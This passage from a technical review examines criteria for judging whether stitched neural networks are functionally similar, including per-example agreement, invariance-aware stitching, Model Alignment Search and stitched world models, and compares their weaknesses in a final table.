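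This criterion detects a case that the stitching penalty misses. In the earlier example with two species, the song and appearance networks were each right in 90% of clips, with independent errors, and a stitch between them had no penalty. But the stitched network would choose the same species as the receiver in only 82% of clips. These are the 81% where the song and appearance networks are both right and the 1% where both are wrong.

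It also rules out stitches that change the receiver's task. If two networks have accuracies $a$ and $b$ on the same images, the share of images on which they choose the same class lies between

$$a + b - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - |a - b|.$$

The birdsong network matched the labels of 6.6% of the ImageNet photographs when intact and 88.4% after stitching at the last layer. The stitched network can therefore agree with the intact one on at most 18% of the photographs.

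Agreement between the receiver and the stitched network is a weak criterion when both are accurate, because their accuracies set a high minimum for it. If the receiver is 97.8% accurate and the stitched network 99.9%, they must choose the same class for at least 97.7% of images, whatever cues they use. Agreement adds information only where the receiver makes mistakes or is unsure, or where the cues in the test images indicate different classes.

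Athanasiadis and colleagues plot the stitched network's agreement with the receiver against the depth of the cut. The curve starts at 100% for the intact receiver and ends at the intact sender's agreement with the receiver. They expect a smooth transition between the two when the networks are similar. The end point is a useful baseline because a late stitch that only reaches it has not increased the sender's agreement with the receiver.

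Mai and colleagues made a cruder comparison, checking only whether each answer was right. At layer 22, exactly one of the two same-network baselines was right on 313 of the satellite photographs. With SigLIP2 as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, the stitched network's result matched SigLIP2's on 202 of these and DINOv2's on 111. With the roles reversed, it matched DINOv2's on 188. In both cases the stitched network matched its sender more often than its receiver, as one would expect with only two of the receiver's layers left.

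On a set of butterfly and moth photographs, the stitched model agreed more often with DINOv2, the stronger model there, than with the other model, whether DINOv2 supplied the early or the later layers. This is partly because the stitched model was usually right. The analysis also counts two wrong answers as a match even if they name different classes.

### Inputs that the sender represents identically

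None of these criteria reliably separates networks that use different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues designed invariance-aware stitching for this purpose. It relies on the fact that if the sender represents two inputs identically at the cut, the stitched network must give the same output for both, whatever the connector does. The stitched network can therefore match the receiver on both inputs only if the receiver also gives the same output for both. The researchers call this requirement forward–backward compatibility.

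To test it, they need inputs that the sender can't distinguish. They generate these with a method from earlier work by Vedant Nanda and colleagues on shared invariances. For each training image $x$, they start with an image $x'$ of random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\|r(x') - r(x)\|}{\|r(x)\|},$$

where $r$ is the sender's representation at the cut. The finished image produces nearly the same activations as $x$, but may look nothing like it, since whatever the sender ignores can remain noise.

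The connector then trains on the generated images, with the receiver's response to the same generated images as its target. With direct matching, and squared distances for simplicity, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s(r(x')) - g_{\le \ell}(x')\|^2 \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\,\|s(r(x)) - g_{\le \ell}(x')\|^2.$$

The connector therefore learns to turn the sender's activations for the ordinary image $x$ into the receiver's activations for the generated image $x'$. The test then measures agreement with $g(x)$ on ordinary images. If the receiver shares the sender's invariances, it responds to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, so training on generated images has little effect on agreement. If it doesn't share them, the connector has learned the wrong targets and agreement falls.

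Suppose the sender is the network that recognises birds by song. A clip generated to match its activations for a wren would have a wren-like soundtrack, but its picture would still be noise, because the picture has no effect on this network. The appearance network would respond to the noise in a way unrelated to wrens. A connector trained on such clips would learn to turn wren song into that response, and would fail on ordinary clips.

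The method requires targets from the receiver. If the connector trains on correct labels instead, $x'$ keeps the label of $x$ and has nearly the same sender activations, so the training hardly differs from ordinary stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed that label training gave similar results on generated and ordinary images. This is also a check that the generated images still carry the class information the sender relies on.

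### Matching the receiver layer by layer

They used three kinds of target from the receiver: its outputs, its activations at the cut, and its activations at every layer from the cut to the last one before the classifier. The last method is functional latent alignment. If the receiver has $n$ layers and $g_{\ell \to i}$ stands for its layers from just after the cut to layer $i$, the connector minimises

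$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=\ell}^{n-1} c_i\, \frac{\|(g_{\ell \to i} \circ s \circ r)(x) - g_{\le i}(x)\|}{\|g_{\le i}(x)\|}\right].$$

The map $g_{\ell \to i}$ changes nothing when $i = \ell$, so the first term is direct matching. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations puts the layers on a common scale. The weights $c_i$ add up to 1 and are equal by default.

Functional latent alignment is a compromise between matching only at the cut and matching only the outputs. In the earlier example of a very small receiver, one connector produced the answer "wren" by activating a unit that is always zero on ordinary clips. Functional latent alignment would penalise that activity directly, whereas matching the outputs might not. A connector that only changed a brightness value the receiver ignores would be penalised at the cut but not at later layers.

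### From an identical network to a shortcut

The main experiment paired one receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with four senders that should be increasingly different from it. The first was the receiver itself. The second was trained the same way from a different initialisation. The third learned its features without labels, which were used only to train its final classifier. The fourth was the network described earlier that relied on coloured pixels.

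With ordinary training images, agreement was high in the deep layers for all four senders. With generated images, agreement fell more steeply with depth for senders further along the series, and it quickly fell to chance for the shortcut-trained sender. The result held for all three kinds of target, although direct matching gave lower agreement than the other two. In this setting, the test removes the false positive that Smith and colleagues found.

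Similar trends appeared in VGG-16, in a small vision transformer, and in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

Training on generated images also made connectors rely less on pixel patterns that neither network had been trained on. When the researchers swapped these patterns between classes, agreement dropped much less than in ordinary stitching. The drop was often close to zero, as in a control that replaced the patterns with random noise.

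Part of this improvement could occur because agreement that is already near chance cannot fall much further. However, reliance on the patterns also shrank when the stitch joined two networks trained on the same task, where that explanation is less plausible. In transformers, connectors trained on the receiver's outputs still relied on the patterns to some extent.

### Robust and ordinary networks

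The test also changed an earlier conclusion about adversarially robust networks, whose training includes images altered slightly to cause mistakes. In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity trained the connector on labels and found that robust and ordinary networks looked functionally similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched two robust and two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in different combinations. They trained and tested the connectors separately on normal images and on images altered to mislead the stitched network.

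Direct matching and functional latent alignment on the usual data gave smooth curves for every combination of networks, which suggests that all the networks were compatible. With generated images, robust and ordinary networks were clearly less similar, and pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other pairs. This fits earlier evidence that robust networks share more of their invariances than ordinary networks, which develop idiosyncratic ones.

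A low score is evidence that two networks have different invariances, but those differences may hardly matter for the inputs the networks normally get. Two ordinary networks that differ only in initialisation agreed less than two robust ones did. The ordinary networks may still use the same cues in photographs and differ mainly in how they respond to strange images made from noise.

### Where invariance-aware stitching can fail

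A high score is less informative near the input, where a sender may preserve almost the whole image. The generated image then has to resemble the original, and the test becomes nearly the same as ordinary stitching. For example, if the colour network's early layers pass on the outlines of digits, the generated images will contain those outlines too, and the stitch can still succeed.

The test is also one-sided, because it uses only the sender's invariances. Suppose the sender uses both song and appearance, and the receiver uses only appearance. Any clip that matches the sender's activations must preserve both, so the receiver will respond normally and the stitch can pass. The difference would show up in the other direction, because a clip generated for the appearance network could have noise as its soundtrack, which would affect the network that also uses song. So it makes sense to combine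 this criterion with stitching in both directions.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check the scores against. They rely on expectations about which networks should be similar. They tested only image classifiers. They also found no single best target for the connector. Stricter matching generally reduced reliance on unseen patterns but gave lower agreement overall.

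Checks in which they stitched a network to itself limit what some of their results can show. In one check, they gave the original image to one half of the network and the generated image to the other. With direct matching, the result was close to perfect on CIFAR-10, as it should be, but on the ImageNet data the two kinds of image diverged noticeably from the early or middle layers on. A larger vision transformer stitched to itself also failed to recover the obvious solution when they used generated images and the receiver's outputs as targets, so low scores from that combination can't be taken as evidence that two networks differ.

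### Swapping activations between networks

A connector may use information in the sender's activations that has no effect on the sender's own behaviour. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, addresses this problem with interventions. Model Alignment Search (MAS) fits a rotation, with a scale factor, for each network. The rotation is meant to put everything that affects behaviour into the first $d$ coordinates and everything else into the rest. A swap then replaces the first part of one network's activation with the first part from another network:

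$$\hat{h}_1 = Q_1^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_1 h_1 + D\,Q_2 h_2\big).$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations of the two networks on different inputs, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the scaled rotations, and $D$ keeps the first $d$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. This form assumes the activations have the same width.

In the main task, a recurrent network reads a sequence of up to 20 objects and then must produce the same number of response symbols. If the first network has read three objects and the second seven, a successful swap from the second into the first should make the first produce seven responses. MAS trains both rotations on swaps from each network into the other and within each network. The score is the share of swaps on new data that produce the expected behaviour, measured in the direction where that share is lowest.

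The swaps within a network guard against counting information that the network doesn't use. Even if the colour network's activations contain the outlines of digits, exchanging only the outlines between two images inside that network would not change the colour it outputs, so the outlines can't be the part that controls its behaviour.

Stitching has no such constraint. Let $z_1$ be the sender's activation in the rotated coordinates. A linear connector can compute any coordinate of the receiver's activation as

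$$z_{2,i} = \sum_k w_{ik}\, z_{1,k},$$

where the sum includes the coordinates that don't affect the sender's behaviour. Grant compared the two methods on recurrent networks with 128-dimensional activations. MAS needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, while stitching was almost perfect with a connector restricted to two.

The algebra proves that a connector can exploit unused information, but the experiment doesn't establish that this connector did. Grant gives a second reason for the gap. Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it needs only one workable activation for each behaviour. A swap replaces only part of the activation, so the new part has to work with the natural variation in the rest. The MAS score also required success in both directions, while the stitching score required it in only one.

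MAS detected a difference between recurrent networks and small transformers that CKA seemed to miss. When trained on the same task, the recurrent networks keep a running count in their hidden state, while the transformers recompute it from the earlier symbols at each step. Swapping hidden states between the two worked poorly, although their CKA was relatively high. MAS also indicated that recurrent networks represent numbers differently depending on whether they learned to reproduce a count, round it or give its remainder after division by four.

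In a test on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, swaps between two models fine-tuned to produce toxic text worked better than swaps between a toxic model and a nontoxic one. For nontoxic models, swaps with another nontoxic model did not differ significantly from swaps with a toxic one.

Networks that rely on different cues can still pass MAS. In the late layers of the song and appearance networks, the part of the activation that controls behaviour may indicate only the species. Swapping it would then change each network's answer as expected, even though one network identified the species from sound and the other from sight. MAS would have to be applied to earlier variables, such as pitch or plumage, to reveal the difference.

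Swaps can also create abnormal activations. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which normal activations fill a disc of radius $\rho$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(\rho, 0)$ and the second from $(0, \rho)$ gives $(\rho, \rho)$, which is 41% further from the origin than the furthest normal activations. Swapping individual coordinates causes the same problem for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found abnormal activations in practice with three common intervention methods.

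Liu and Chen demonstrated the risk for distributed alignment search, the single-network method on which MAS builds. When they prevented it from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, it still produced apparent successes, mostly through hidden pathways they had planted. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended on these pathways from nearly all to under 5% for the unrestricted method, but it did not remove the restricted method's false successes. Grant also acknowledges that MAS can't guarantee complete separation of relevant from irrelevant activity.

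### Planning with stitched world models

A harder task can require a connector to do more than send each class to a convenient target. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, stitched networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. A planner uses such a world model to predict the results of many action sequences and choose a good one. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can accumulate.

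Each model had a six-layer predictor that received images through a different frozen encoder: DINOv2, SigLIP or MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images). The stitched models combined the first three layers of one predictor with the last three of another. The table gives the percentage of planning tasks they solved in two navigation environments.

| Sender into receiver | PointMaze | Intact receiver | Wall | Intact receiver |
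|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP | 90 | 100 | 62 | 86 |
| SigLIP into DINOv2 | 76 | 100 | 64 | 90 |
| DINOv2 into MAE | 84 | 88 | 42 | 56 |
| SigLIP into MAE | 88 | 88 | 50 | 56 |
| MAE into DINOv2 | 74 | 100 | 2 | 90 |
| MAE into SigLIP | 72 | 100 | 0 | 86 |

Li and colleagues conclude that strong world models have exchangeable internal features. But by the thresholds common in image classification, most of these stitches fail. Even between the two strongest models, the success rate in Wall fell by 24 and 26 points. The percentages are all even numbers, which is consistent with 50 trials per result. If so, their standard errors are up to 7 points, and the smaller differences in the table mean little.

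The retention score used to judge the stitches divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two intact rates. Dividing by this product raises the scores of stitches between weak models. SigLIP into MAE in Wall scores $0.50/(0.86 \times 0.56) = 1.04$, although the stitched model does worse than either intact one. DINOv2 into SigLIP has a higher success rate but scores 0.80.

The two combinations that failed with MAE as the sender solved over 70% of tasks in PointMaze, so success depends heavily on the task. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to MAE's weakness in Wall and to errors that build up over several predictions. MAE's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the intact MAE model solved 56% of the tasks, and its first three layers must contain enough information to do that. The connector may have been unable to translate this information for the receiver, or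 training may have failed to find a connector that could.

The test is also less strict than the task suggests. The connectors were two-layer nonlinear networks, and a second trained network adjusted the receiver's output. The experiments included no same-network baseline or stitch with an untrained predictor, so it is unclear how much of the planning ability came from these added networks. The researchers also chose the depth of the cut from results for DINOv2 into SigLIP, where success in Wall rose from 30% with one sender layer to 38% with two and 62% with three.

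### Withholding part of the question

Bagheri made the receiver's computation necessary by withholding an input from the sender. The sender gets two numbers, $s$ and $r_1$, and computes $m = (s + r_1) \bmod 4$. The receiver gets the sender's activations and a third number, $r_2$, and has to compute $(m + r_2) \bmod 4$. Since the sender doesn't get $r_2$, it can't predict the final answer better than the chance accuracy of 25%.

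The exchange worked well across 2,450 ordered pairs of networks, with an average score of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the receiver's performance with a corrupted input and 1 is its performance with its own normal activations. The average score was 0.05 when the sender's input was corrupted too. In a second experiment, the sender stored four facts before the receiver got a question about one of them. The answers were continuous values, so a connector could not have relied on a short list of targets.

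These networks were trained to use a shared format, so their success isn't evidence that independently trained networks would stitch. But the same design could improve stitching experiments by ruling out the case in which the sender has already determined the answer and the receiver only has to pass it on. The networks could still rely on different cues. In the arithmetic task, $m$ has only four possible values, so four well-separated clusters would be enough to convey it, however the sender had formed them.

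### The criteria compared

In the table, "partly" means that a criterion detects the failure only under some of the conditions described above.

| Criterion | Connector learns the task | Stitch works only one way | Answers differ from the receiver's | Networks use different cues | Sender ignores the information it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-network baseline | Yes | No | No | No | No |
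| Both directions | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agreement on each example | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Invariance-aware stitching | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, if the sender has discarded the receiver's cue | No |
| Model Alignment Search | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if it separates the relevant activity |
| Harder tasks | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
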